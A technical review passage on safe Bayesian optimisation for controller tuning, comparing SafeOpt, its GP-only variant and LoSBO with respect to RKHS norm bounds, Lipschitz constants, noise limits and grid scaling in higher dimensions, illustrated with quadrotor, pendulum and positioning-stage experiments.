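Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, state that reasonable prior knowledge does not in general yield any upper limit on the norm. One difficulty is that the norm depends on the kernel as much as on the function. On the range from −1 to 1, the wave sin(2πx) has a steepest slope of 6.3, whichever kernel the engineer chooses. In the paper's experiments, its norm is 4.5 under the Matérn 1/2 kernel and 21.2 under the next smoother Matérn kernel. For the gently falling function exp(−0.5x), the two norms are 1.74 and 1.85. No fixed factor converts one norm to the other, and even an engineer who knows the exact performance curve still has to calculate B.

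Drawing functions from the GP prior gave a usable L, but it does not help set B. On a grid of N inputs, the squared norm of a random draw follows a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom, so the norm is close to √N. It is about 50 for the 2,500 grid points of the 2015 synthetic test. Doubling the number of points per dimension would raise it to about 100, even though the kind of function is the same. On a continuous range, the draws almost surely have no finite norm. The norm bound therefore describes functions that are smoother than typical draws from the GP, and the prior does not show how much smoother.

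If an engineer took B = 50 from the prior, β would be above 50, whereas the formula that treats f as a random draw gave 5.9 for the same grid.

### Estimating B from measurements

Measurements give a lower limit on the norm. Among all functions that pass through the measured scores, one has the smallest norm, and its square is

‖f̂‖² = Yᵀ K⁻¹ Y.

If the scores carry no noise, the true norm is at least ‖f̂‖. A seed score of 1.5 means the norm is at least 1.5. With a squared-exponential kernel, a second flight half a length scale away that scores 1.3 leaves this lower limit at 1.5, while a score of 0.5 raises it to 2.3. After a surprisingly sharp change, the engineer thus learns that B was too small. No finite number of measurements gives an upper limit, because f could still have a narrow spike between the tested inputs.

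Wenzel and colleagues estimate the upper limit by watching how ‖f̂‖ grows as the measurements become denser. Let g be the largest distance from any input to its nearest measurement. For kernels of finite smoothness, such as the Matérn family, and functions somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, they prove that the part of the norm still missing shrinks at least as fast as a power of g. Their first method fits the curve

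‖f̂‖² ≈ c − c′ gᵇ

to a sequence of ever denser data sets and takes √c as the norm. The second method fits the differences between successive interpolants and adds up the resulting series, which gives an estimate that should lie above the true norm.

Wenzel and colleagues tested both methods on nine functions, with up to 513 measurements for one parameter and 6,561 for two. Where the true norm was known, the estimates were accurate. For the sine wave with a norm of 21.192, the first method gave 21.190 and the second 21.288. They write that the second method always gave an upper limit, but for the same wave under the roughest kernel it gave 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. An error that small would not matter in a controller, but it shows that the method estimates a limit and does not guarantee one. They call the step from the theorem to finitely many measurements heuristic.

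The larger problem for SafeOpt is that the method needs noise-free measurements that densely cover the whole range, and all of them must be safe. An engineer who could safely measure the quadrotor at 513 settings would have little need for SafeOpt. The theory also does not yet cover the squared-exponential kernel.

The method is useful when f takes a lot of computation but is harmless to evaluate. Wenzel and colleagues estimated a norm of 46 for the control law of a simulated chemical reactor, and the resulting error bounds held at every point of a 100 by 100 grid. For the quadrotor, a simulator could supply such data, but the engineer would still have to bound the norm of the simulator's error, just as with L.

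PACSBO, which Tokmak, Schön and Baumann proposed in 2024, and a 2025 successor by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues estimate B during safe Bayesian optimisation. Their stated guarantees are statistical and don't require a known norm. The data give only a lower limit on the norm, and getting an upper limit from it requires information about how much larger true norms tend to be, which has to come from an assumed population of functions. Wenzel and colleagues therefore class both methods with those that treat f as random. The guarantee then applies to functions drawn from that population, whereas SafeOpt's theorem covers every function of norm at most B. For an engineer with one quadrotor, it matters whether that quadrotor's score function is typical of the population.

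Data from earlier tasks can supply part of the missing knowledge. SaMBO, a method from 2022, learns the GP prior from such data before the new run begins. An engineer who has tuned ten similar quadrotors can then start with a kernel that fits them. This assumes that the eleventh quadrotor is similar too. A heavier payload, for example, could break that assumption, and the old data would not show it.

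### Sampling in place of a formula

The scenario approach, a technique from control engineering, replaces an analytical bound with the extremes of many random samples from a distribution. A theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that another sample from the same distribution falls outside those extremes.

In their paper on noise models, Tokmak and colleagues apply this only to the measurement noise, and B still has to be known. In each trial, the algorithm draws simulated noise values and takes the largest absolute value as its noise limit. With one measured function and both of the method's risk settings at 1 per cent, it needs 508 draws in the first trial and 1,104 in the twentieth. The method can handle heavy-tailed noise and noise that varies between settings, if the engineer can simulate it.

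The drawback is that the bound allows for every noise value pushing the prediction in the same harmful direction. When the quadrotor repeats one setting, the half-width of the interval therefore approaches the noise limit instead of zero. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest of 508 draws is typically a little above 0.3. If the seed's true score is 0.5, its lower bound then settles at about 0.2. The nearest neighbour in the earlier example needed a margin of 0.25. Repeated flights could reach that margin with the usual noise allowance, but they normally would not with this bound.

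Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, sample whole functions and need neither B nor L. They model f as a weighted sum of chosen basis functions with random weights. For each sample, the algorithm draws a set of weights, subtracts simulated noise from the measured scores, and changes the weights as little as possible so that the function passes through the corrected scores. The lower and upper bounds at each input are the smallest and largest values of the sampled functions there. An input is safe if its lower bound is at least h.

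The number of functions that must be sampled depends on the grid. For 1,000 candidates, a 10 per cent risk and 99.9 per cent confidence, the basic theorem requires 21,338 functions, although only 41 of them determined the bounds in the example. A refined version adjusts the requirement after sampling, based on how many functions determine the bounds. It needed 674 functions for the final bounds and 1,877 in total, and gave narrower bounds over most of the range.

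The researchers tested this method on a real Furuta pendulum, a pendulum on a motor-driven rotating arm. They tuned two controller parameters on a grid of 10,201 candidates, starting from one safe setting. In 20 trials, none of them unsafe, the algorithm found a controller that kept the pendulum much steadier.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker than this result might suggest, because it limits the risk in each trial, whereas SafeOpt's δ covers the whole run. At 10 per cent per trial, it would allow about two unsafe trials in 20. The theorem also assumes that the true function follows the same distribution as the samples, even after the data have come in. For the pendulum, this meant choosing Matérn 3/2 basis functions with a length scale of 0.01 and normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. These numbers replace B and L, and an engineer can get them wrong in the same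 way. However, sampled functions are easier to judge than a norm, because the engineer can plot a few dozen and see whether any resembles a plausible performance curve. They can also contain jumps, which neither a Lipschitz constant nor a squared-exponential kernel allows.

### Whether an engineer can know L

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem L is. Bottero and colleagues consider it another setting that is hard to choose. Fiedler and colleagues assume that the engineer knows L and criticise only B, which they call "very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge".

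Part of the disagreement arises because L can be used in two ways. In the tests by Bottero and colleagues, L only identified expanders, and in that role it is a tuning parameter whose best value depends on f. Fiedler and colleagues use L to certify inputs. The part of the safety argument that depends on L then holds for any valid value, so the engineer needs an upper limit rather than the best value.

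A limit on a slope is also easier to discuss than a limit on a norm. The slope has units and does not depend on the kernel. An experienced engineer can object that a change of 71 per unit is absurd for this vehicle, but few people could judge whether a norm of 10 is reasonable. If the engineer can defend a value of L for only part of the parameter range, they can restrict the candidates to that part.

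In their work on sampled functions, Tokmak and colleagues say that L is easier to interpret than B but is also typically unknown. Stenger and colleagues call finding an upper limit for L "not trivial", and two of them, Menn and Trimpe, also co-wrote the paper that assumes L is known. The steepest slope often lies near the edge of stability, where the engineer has no flight data and the model of the vehicle is least reliable. L is therefore the better constant to base a safety case on when physics or a trusted simulator limits the slope there. Without such a limit, an L based on experience with well-behaved settings is as much a guess as B.

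## Methods that drop one of the two assumptions

SafeOpt's safety proof needs both a valid L and a valid B, so an engineer who can justify only one of them has no guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues removed L from the safe-set rule and certified inputs using only the GP's confidence intervals. Fiedler and colleagues instead removed B and certified inputs using L and a bound on the measurement noise.

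### Certifying inputs from the GP alone

For their quadrotor flights, Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L because it was one more number to tune. In their 2016 paper on safety constraints, Berkenkamp and colleagues add that the kernel already encodes how smooth f is and is more intuitive to choose. Their safe set is

S_t = all x in D for which μ_{t−1}(x) − β σ_{t−1}(x) ≥ h.

An input is safe if its own lower bound is at least h, even if it has no certified neighbour. The table compares this rule with the Lipschitz rule on the earlier example of one flight at the seed, which scored 1.5, with h = 0 and a squared-exponential kernel. Distances are in length scales, and L is 2 per length scale.

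| β | Lower bound at the seed | Reach of the GP rule | Reach of the Lipschitz rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

At β = 2 the two rules reach almost equally far. Increasing β shortens the reach of the GP rule much more than that of the Lipschitz rule, because the GP rule multiplies β by the large standard deviation at the new input, while the Lipschitz rule multiplies it only by the small standard deviation at the seed.

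The modified algorithm also uses the plain GP intervals, without intersecting each one with its predecessor. Later low scores can therefore correct a lower bound that was too high, but the safe set can shrink and even lose the seed. In the earlier example of a seed that scores 0.5, the first flight gave a lower bound of −0.50 at β = 10, so the rule above would leave the safe set empty. The version in the paper on safety constraints avoids this by always keeping the seed set in S_t.

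The rule certifies each input without relying on its neighbours, so the prior matters more than it does in SafeOpt. If h lies more than β prior standard deviations below the prior mean, the rule certifies every candidate before the first flight. This is correct if β is at least as large as the true norm, because f then cannot fall as low as h. If β is arbitrarily set to 2, the rule would certify the whole grid without that guarantee.

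### Finding expanders with a pretended measurement

SafeOpt identifies expanders by using L to extend the upper bound at a certified input to a neighbour. Without L, the algorithm tests each certified input x by adding a hypothetical noise-free measurement there, equal to the upper bound u_t(x), and recomputing the GP. If the lower bound at some uncertified x′ is then at least h, x is an expander.

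Suppose the candidates are half a length scale apart and β is 2. After the single flight at the seed, the safe set consists of the seed and its two nearest neighbours. The input one length scale from the seed is uncertified, with a lower bound of −0.69. The certified neighbour in between has an upper bound of 2.27. Pretending to measure that value at the neighbour raises the lower bound at the uncertified input to 1.77, so the neighbour is an expander. The seed is not an expander, because pretending to measure its upper bound of 1.68 raises the same lower bound only to −0.57.

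This test takes far more computation than subtracting L times a distance. For every certified input, the algorithm must invert a new kernel matrix and compute new lower bounds at the uncertified candidates. If half the settings on a grid of 10,000 are certified, a full check would require up to 25 million lower bounds per trial.

Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid most of this work, because the algorithm only needs the widest interval among expanders and maximisers. The algorithm first finds the widest interval among the maximisers. It then goes through the certified inputs with wider intervals than that, starting with the widest, and stops at the first expander. It typically checks few inputs or none. In the quadrotor experiments, the calculations for one trial took well under a second on an ordinary laptop.

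### What the GP rule still guarantees

If the confidence intervals contain f everywhere, an input whose lower bound is at least h is safe. The safety proof consists of this step alone. It guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − δ, the same as SafeOpt's theorem, provided that the engineer computes β from a valid B.

SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the reachable optimum does not carry over to this rule, and Berkenkamp and colleagues write that full exploration is difficult to prove for it. In SafeOpt's proof, the algorithm measures an expander until its confidence interval is narrower than ε, then uses L to certify the neighbour as safe. Without L, a narrow interval at one input is not enough to certify its neighbour, because repeated measurements at the first input cannot reduce the standard deviation at the neighbour below a certain positive level.

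Suppose the seed's true score is 0.5, h is 0, and the engineer flies the seed until no uncertainty about its score remains. The GP rule then certifies inputs up to 0.25 length scales away with β = 2, but only up to 0.05 length scales away with β = 10. If the nearest other candidate is beyond that distance, exploration ends at the seed. In the original SafeOpt, a larger β only delays expansion, but in this variant it also affects where expansion stops on a grid.

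Safety now depends entirely on β and the kernel. If the engineer enters a length scale four times the true one, the reach of 0.66 length scales at β = 2 corresponds to 2.6 true length scales, where the correlation with the seed is only 0.03. The seed's score provides almost no information about f at that distance, yet the rule certifies the input. A valid L, chosen independently, would have limited the step correctly, because the wrong length scale does not change the interval at the seed.

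Bottero and colleagues tested this variant, which certifies safety from the GP alone. Certification almost never failed when the functions came from the assumed GP, but about 5 per cent of trials were unsafe in the simulated pole-balancing task. The violation rates that Fiedler and colleagues measured for β = 2 do not apply directly to this variant, because all their SafeOpt runs used L.

Fiedler and colleagues excluded variants without L from their study because they held that an algorithm should use a Lipschitz bound if one is known. Berkenkamp and colleagues, however, had no L that they trusted. The kernel-distance rule replaces L with B, but it still certifies an input as safe from a neighbouring input, so it does not rely on the GP's prediction at the input being certified.

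### The first quadrotor flights

Stenger and colleagues credit this work with introducing safe Bayesian optimisation to control and robotics. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 and measured its motion with overhead cameras. The algorithm tuned two gains, which determine how strongly the controller reacts to position error and to velocity. In each trial the quadrotor had to move one metre, and the score combined its position error, velocity, pitch and control effort over five seconds.

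The grid had 10,000 evenly spaced settings, with both gains between −0.6 and 0.1, and deliberately included positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. The seed was the setting (−0.4, −0.4), which gave stable but poor flight. The GP used a Matérn 3/2 kernel with a length scale of 0.05 for each gain, and β was 2.

The safety threshold had to be a little below the seed's score, because an equal threshold would leave no margin for certifying neighbouring settings as safe. The printed formula subtracts 95 per cent of the seed's score from the score of each new setting and sets the threshold at zero. Since the scores are negative costs, this would make the seed itself unsafe. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the sign of the margin.

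In 30 flights, the algorithm tested no setting that scored below the threshold. The first three flights used settings close together near the seed. Later flights spread out over the safe region, and the last stage refined the settings with the highest scores. The final controller reached the new position faster and more smoothly than the seed. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where the GP was most uncertain and the controller was unstable.

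This shows that the method can tune a real vehicle in few flights, but it is weak evidence about the risk. If each flight had a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe, all 30 would still be safe about one time in five. The multiplier is also not entirely certain, because a two-page account of the experiment by Berkenkamp and colleagues describes intervals of three standard deviations, while the full paper gives two.

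### Safety limits separate from the score

A single score can be a poor measure of danger. SafeOpt-MC, where MC stands for multiple constraints, therefore allows the engineer to define separate safety functions g₁ to g_q alongside the performance function f. An input x is safe if

gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i from 1 to q.

Each flight yields one measurement of f and one of every safety function. A single GP covers all of them by treating the function's index as an additional input, so the kernel can describe correlations between them. In the version without L, the algorithm certifies x as safe only if the lower bound of every gᵢ at x is at least zero. It then tests the expander or maximiser with the widest interval for any of the functions. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest dividing each width by that function's prior standard deviation to make the widths comparable.

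The accepted risk δ covers all the functions jointly, and B bounds the norm of the combined function. The theoretical multiplier grows faster than with one function, because t flights produce (q + 1)t measurements and the information gain must include them all. The paper proves SafeOpt's near-optimality result for a version that uses L, but the flights used the version without it. Berkenkamp and colleagues note in the 2021 journal version that StageOpt adopted their multi-constraint model.

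A crash showed why the separate limits were necessary. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two parameters of a nonlinear controller, the time constant τ and the damping ratio ζ, starting from τ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.8. At first, they defined safety only by the score, which was based on the average position error. The algorithm certified time constants as low as 0.3, which make the quadrotor react very aggressively. Such settings can amplify measurement noise while keeping the position error small, so even correct confidence intervals on the score could not protect the vehicle, and the run ended in a serious crash.

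The researchers then limited the angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second. The manoeuvre was difficult to fly below 0.4, so typical settings had a margin of less than 0.1. The algorithm stopped expanding before it violated the limit. It increased the damping ratio instead, which allowed a slightly smaller time constant and better performance within the limit.

In another experiment, the quadrotor flew a circle of one-metre radius at one metre per second. The average position error was limited to 0.2 metres, and the limit on angular velocity was the same as before. The seed controller lagged behind the moving reference and flew too small a circle. The optimised controller tracked the reference closely, and every setting tested during the optimisation stayed within both limits.

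The researchers then treated speed as a context, a condition that the engineer sets before each flight. They added a kernel for speed so that the GP could use results at one speed to predict those at others. For each new flight they chose the highest speed at which some setting was certifiably safe under the GP, and they reached 1.8 metres per second. The best settings at one metre per second would have been unsafe at this speed, so the best time constant became larger.

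The transfer saved flights but added another assumption. At speeds the quadrotor had never flown, the certificate depended on the kernel's length scale for speed, which the researchers set to 0.25. Overestimating that length scale would make the GP too confident at higher speeds, just as overestimating the length scales for the controller parameters makes it too confident about untested parameters.

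### LoSBO: certifying inputs without B

Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO) keeps L and removes the GP from the safety rule. Fiedler and colleagues assume instead that the noise never exceeds a known limit E. A reading y_t at the tested input x_t certifies x if

y_t − E − L · d(x_t, x) ≥ h.

LoSBO adds an input to the safe set if a reading, minus the noise bound E and minus the Lipschitz bound L times the distance from the measured input, is at least the safety threshold h. It never removes an input from the set. With h = 0, E = 0.3 and L = 2 per length scale, if the first reading is 1.5, LoSBO certifies every input within 0.6 length scales of the measured one.

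The safety proof is short. The reading is y_t = f(x_t) + n_t, and the noise n_t is at most E, so f(x_t) is at least y_t − E. If L is valid, then

f(x) ≥ f(x_t) − L · d(x_t, x) ≥ y_t − E − L · d(x_t, x) ≥ h.

The seeds are safe by assumption, so every input that LoSBO tests is certain to be safe, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee allows a failure probability of δ. The proof requires a limit only on noise that makes a reading too high. A gust that lowers the score makes LoSBO more cautious but cannot make it unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues note that E can vary between inputs and over time, as long as the engineer knows it.

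LoSBO combines SafeOpt's way of choosing trials with an older safety rule. Fiedler and colleagues trace the argument behind that rule to system identification, in which engineers bound an unknown function from a known slope limit and noise limit. In 2020, Sergeyev and colleagues had already studied a deterministic relative of SafeOpt, restricted to one parameter and without Bayesian optimisation.

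### Why β no longer affects safety

LoSBO's rule does not use μ, σ or β. The GP only determines which certified inputs are expanders or maximisers, which of them to test next and which one to recommend. A bad model can waste flights or leave the engineer with a mediocre controller, but it cannot make LoSBO certify an unsafe setting.

The engineer can therefore choose β for good exploration and re-estimate the length scale during the run, changes that SafeOpt's safety theorem does not cover. The function f does not have to belong to the kernel's RKHS, so the method remains safe even if the performance curve has corners.

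As published, LoSBO still intersects each confidence interval with the previous one. This limits the benefit of adjusting β during a run, because the intersection keeps the old, narrower interval when a larger β produces a wider one. An engineer who wants to change β or the kernel after the first flights would do better to use the GP intervals without intersecting them. LoSBO's safety guarantee still holds with this change, because its proof does not use the intervals.

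### How LoSBO compared with SafeOpt

Fiedler and colleagues included LoSBO in their test of SafeOpt with different multipliers. All but 0.018 per cent of LoSBO's million runs moved beyond the starting inputs, and none was unsafe. Its final performance was 90.90 per cent, compared with 82.45 per cent for SafeOpt with the correct B and 88.75 per cent for SafeOpt with β fixed at 2. LoSBO also used β = 2, but an overly optimistic interval could affect only which safe input it tried next.

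The experiment had one parameter and 20 trials per run. Both algorithms received a valid L, calculated from the true function. The experiment therefore tested how well LoSBO explores when L is valid, but not what happens when an engineer has to guess L.

The starting inputs were also favourable. According to the text, the researchers drew them from the stretch around the function's maximum where f was at least h + E, so every run began with some margin above h and an unbroken safe route to the best input. The table's caption gives two starting inputs per run, but the text describes one.

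The measurement noise was uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, and E was 0.02, so the noise limit hardly reduced the certified distance. According to the paper, however, SafeOpt's GP used a noise variance of 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the largest possible error. With B = 10 and δ = 0.01, SafeOpt's interval after one measurement then extends about 1.03 on either side of the prediction. A noise variance of 0.0001 would have reduced this to about 0.14 under the same proven formula.

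Part of LoSBO's advantage may therefore come from this noise setting rather than from the removal of B. The comparison shows that LoSBO can explore well with a simple choice of β, but not how large its advantage would be over SafeOpt with a better noise model.

LoSBO also outperformed SafeOpt with a computed β in tests on functions from a Matérn kernel and in tests where the GP had the wrong length scale. When the length scale was four times too long, SafeOpt's performance appeared to fall more than LoSBO's. LoSBO's safety proof still applied in these tests because L and E were correct.

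### What the noise limit costs

SafeOpt can average many readings at one input, so its lower bound approaches the true score. LoSBO evaluates each reading separately and subtracts the full E every time. Repeated flights at one input still help LoSBO, because the highest reading certifies the most inputs as safe and later low readings do not remove any.

This works well if the noise is uniform between −E and E. After n flights at one setting, the best lower bound is on average 2E/(n + 1) below the true score, which is a tenth of E after 19 flights. If the engineer sets E above the largest noise that can occur, the gap never closes completely.

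Normal noise is unbounded, so no finite noise bound E makes LoSBO's guarantee certain. The table uses the earlier example, in which the seed has a true score of 0.5, the threshold is 0 and the neighbour needs a margin of 0.25. The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| E | Noise needed to certify the neighbour | Average number of flights needed | Chance that noise exceeds E in 20 flights |
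|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | at least +0.05 | 3 | 2.7% |
| 0.4 | at least +0.15 | 15 | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | at least +0.25 | 161 | 0.0006% |

In the same example, SafeOpt needed 33 flights with B = 10 and 1 flight with β fixed at 2. LoSBO's result depends heavily on E, and a cautious E can stall it much as a cautious B stalls SafeOpt. In this example, LoSBO can certify the neighbour only after a reading that happens to be too high. An E that is too small is therefore especially dangerous, because the readings that let LoSBO certify the most are often those with the largest upward errors.

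Fiedler and colleagues defend the assumption of bounded noise as common in control engineering and easy to interpret. This defence is reasonable for a position sensor with a specified maximum error. It is weaker for a score affected by gusts or differences in the starting position, because the engineer may know the typical variation but not its limit.

In their experiments, they set E to twice the true noise limit to avoid false alarms. A setting whose true score is exactly h is safe, but noise can push its reading below the threshold and trigger an emergency stop. With the doubled limit, every newly certified setting has a true score that exceeds h by at least the noise limit, so its reading stays at or above h. This also satisfies the stricter definition used by Stenger and colleagues, who apply the threshold to the measurement, but it makes each certified ball smaller.

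### Exploration without a guarantee

LoSBO has no equivalent of SafeOpt's theorem about finding the reachable optimum. The GP can establish that a setting scores close to 0.5 even when no single reading is high enough to certify the next setting.

Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore on some functions, although they saw no such case in their experiments. They note that it performed excellently in those experiments and that an engineer can adjust β if the search is unsatisfactory. Adjusting β helps if the algorithm keeps choosing uninformative inputs, but not if E or L is so large that no measurement can show a new input to be safe, because β is not part of the safety rule.

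The grid imposes the same kind of limit as in SafeOpt. With grid spacing Δ, a reading must be at least h + E + L · Δ to certify the next candidate. Dropping B removes one assumption, but an overestimated L can still stop exploration at the seed.

### When L is wrong

If L is underestimated, LoSBO can certify unsafe inputs as safe, just as the original SafeOpt can. Even if the GP predicts a low score at such an input, LoSBO does not use that prediction to reverse the certification.

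In their 2025 summary, Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that the method's applicability "clearly hinges on these assumptions" and leave engineers to judge the assumptions case by case. In their 2024 paper, they reject estimating the Lipschitz constant L during the run when no failure is acceptable, because the measurements used for the estimate must already be safe.

An engineer who doubts both sets of assumptions could require a new setting to pass both LoSBO's test and the GP rule. The setting would then be safe if either L and E were valid or the confidence intervals were correct. The original SafeOpt rule lacks this protection because its proof needs both L and the intervals to be correct. However, requiring both tests would certify fewer settings than either test alone, so exploration would be more likely to stall.

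The 2024 paper tested LoSBO only on synthetic functions, for which the researchers could calculate L. It also presents LoS-GP-UCB, a variant that applies LoSBO's safety rule without a grid. The 2025 summary lists tuning an automotive tracking controller and handling several safety constraints as ongoing work.

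## Why a grid of candidates fails in higher dimensions

Each additional parameter multiplies the number of candidates on SafeOpt's grid. A grid fine enough for SafeOpt to expand its safe set may have 441 candidates with two controller parameters and 86 million with six. Methods without a grid avoid this growth, but as parameters are added, each measurement still certifies a smaller share of the range as safe, and there is more to learn about the function.

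### Which steps need a finite list

The GP itself needs no grid. SafeOpt needs one because it builds its sets by going through candidates:

- To update the safe set, it compares every certified input with every candidate.
- To find the expanders, it compares each certified input with the uncertified candidates until it finds one within reach.
- To find the maximisers, it goes through the certified inputs once for the best lower bound and again to compare each upper bound with it.
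- To choose the next trial, it searches the expanders and maximisers for the widest interval.

SafeOpt also stores an interval for every candidate, because it intersects each new interval with the previous one. Berkenkamp and colleagues restrict their theory to finite sets because the algorithm has to measure the size of the safe set, which is easy if it can count the members.

On a continuous range, any certified input could certify others, whether or not the quadrotor had flown it. The safe set would be a union of infinitely many balls with different radii. To decide whether an input is an expander, the algorithm would have to search everywhere outside this union for a point that the input could certify. A numerical search can miss such a point, while a finite list lets the algorithm check every candidate.

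### The cost of a sufficiently fine grid

Suppose each parameter runs from 0 to 1, the Lipschitz constant L is 10, and the lower bounds of certified inputs are 0.5 above the safety threshold. SafeOpt can then certify inputs up to 0.05 away, so the grid spacing must be at most 0.05. That requires 21 points per axis and 21^d candidates for d parameters. A naive program that compares every candidate with every other makes about 21^(2d) comparisons. The times below assume a billion comparisons per second.

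| Parameters | Candidates | Comparisons per trial | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 441 | 190,000 | 0.0002 seconds |
| 3 | 9,261 | 86 million | 0.09 seconds |
| 4 | 194,481 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 38 seconds |
| 6 | 86 million | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 85 days |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9 billion years |

The check is much faster if the program compares each certified input only with the candidates within its reach. With a margin of 0.5, these are its 12 direct neighbours on the six-dimensional grid. The program then needs about a billion comparisons, which takes one second instead of 85 days. With a margin of 1.0, 484 candidates are within reach, and the check takes about 40 seconds.

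However, the program still has to compute and store a confidence interval for every candidate. With ten parameters, the lower and upper bounds alone would fill about 270 terabytes. More efficient code makes a few more dimensions feasible, but each added parameter still multiplies the number of candidates by 21.

### Why a coarser grid does not help

If the engineer used 11 points per axis instead of 21, the six-dimensional grid would shrink from 86 million candidates to 1.8 million, but SafeOpt would never leave the seed. The spacing would double to 0.1, so each step would need a margin of 1.0, and only 0.5 is available.

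The next table shows what happens if the engineer can use at most 10,000 candidates, the number Berkenkamp and colleagues used for two gains. L is still 10.

| Parameters | Points per axis | Spacing | Margin needed for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

If the engineer has scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1, a margin of 3.3 is very rare and a margin of 10 is practically impossible.

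Scattering the candidates at random works better than a grid in ten dimensions, but not well enough. With 10,000 other candidates, a ball of radius 0.36 around any one candidate contains fewer than one of them on average. SafeOpt therefore typically needs a margin of about 3.6 or more to reach the nearest neighbour.

Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) write in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* that with more than ten parameters, safe methods may struggle to expand at all because the candidates are too sparse. In one of their tests, the inputs had 1,000 dimensions, although the functions varied along only 40 directions. SafeOpt did not expand beyond its starting points in that test.

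### Measured run times

For the quadrotor with two parameters, the calculations for one trial took well under a second. In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) measured the computation time with five inputs while tuning a motor-driven positioning stage accurate to within 10 micrometres. The inputs were four controller gains and the distance the stage moves in one step. They compared SafeOpt on a grid with their own version, which uses numerical optimisation instead of a grid. Both versions used the GP's confidence intervals, without the Lipschitz constant L, to certify inputs as safe.

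At first, both versions needed about ten seconds per iteration. The grid version then slowed down until a single iteration took 20 minutes, although the measurement took 1.2 seconds. Zagorowska and colleagues stopped it after 50 iterations and 253 minutes. The version without a grid completed 100 iterations in 37 minutes.

Most of the computing time went into using hypothetical measurements to find expanders. The grid version tried one at every certified candidate, and each calculation took longer as real measurements accumulated. Both versions took a similar time to find the best inputs within the safe set.

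In a simulation with three controller parameters, the difference was much smaller. The grid version took 56 seconds, while the version without a grid took 17 seconds and found a slightly better controller.

### How many parameters are too many

Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt-type algorithms impractical for more than three parameters. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) say in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* that the discretised domain makes SafeOpt hard to apply beyond three dimensions. The two statements are not independent evidence, because Fiedler and colleagues cite this paper, among other works, for their claim. Both agree with the calculation above, in which three parameters are easy but a naive program already takes 38 seconds per trial with four.

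The limit also depends on the function. If L were 2 instead of 10, a margin of 0.5 would allow a spacing of 0.25, or five points per axis. A six-dimensional grid would then have only 15,625 candidates, which a naive program could compare in a quarter of a second. An engineer should therefore calculate the grid size from L and the margin at the seed before ruling out a fourth or fifth parameter.

Some machines have far too many parameters for any such adjustment to help. Kirschner and colleagues wanted to tune up to 40 parameters of a free-electron laser, a large accelerator that produces X-ray pulses. With 40 parameters, even a grid with two values per parameter would contain 1.1 trillion settings. A measurement on this machine takes less than a second, so an algorithm that needs minutes to choose each trial would waste most of the available time.

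### One measurement certifies less of the range

Suppose a certified input has a margin of 0.4 and L is 2, so it certifies every input in a ball of radius 0.2 around it. The table shows how much of the unit cube this ball fills if it lies entirely inside. The last column gives the smallest number of such balls whose combined volume is at least that of the cube.

| Parameters | Share of the range in one ball | Balls needed, at least |
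|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.6% | 8 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 30 |
| 6 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.000026% | 3.8 million |

These figures do not involve a grid. They are not counts of flights either, because one measurement can raise the GP's lower bounds at several untested inputs, each of which can then certify a ball of its own. Still, thirty flights can explore most of a safe region in two dimensions but almost none of one in ten dimensions.

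The ball may also get smaller as parameters are added. If the score can change by 2 per unit of each parameter separately, its slope in a diagonal direction can be as high as 2√d. With ten parameters, L must then be 6.3, which reduces the ball's radius from 0.2 to 0.063 and its volume by another factor of 100,000.

Certifying inputs from the GP alone leads to the same problem. In the earlier example, the GP rule had a reach of 0.66 length scales. If the length scale is 0.3, the rule can again certify only inputs within a ball of radius about 0.2.

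The main difficulty is finding the right direction, because even the longest diagonal of the ten-dimensional cube is only 3.2 units, which a straight path covers in 16 steps of 0.2. The growth in volume therefore affects SafeOpt more than a goal-directed method such as GoOSE.

### There is more to learn

The information gain γ rises with dimension because more inputs with nearly independent scores fit in the range. With a squared-exponential kernel, the scores of inputs two length scales apart are roughly independent. If the length scale is a quarter of the range, three such inputs fit along each axis, which gives 9 inputs in two dimensions and 59,049 in ten.

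With three values per parameter, an engineer tuning two parameters can test all nine settings three times in thirty flights. With ten parameters, each of the thirty flights could test a setting where the GP's standard deviation had barely fallen since before the first flight. More than 59,000 other settings would still be untested, and the standard deviation there would also remain close to its initial value.

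A higher information gain also increases the confidence multiplier, though the effect is smaller. Suppose the noise variance and δ are both 0.01. In the determinant form of the multiplier, the noise allowance is 7.8 for thirty flights spread over the nine settings and 12.2 for thirty flights at nearly independent settings. With B = 10, the multiplier rises from 17.8 to 22.2, which makes every interval about a quarter wider for the same standard deviation.

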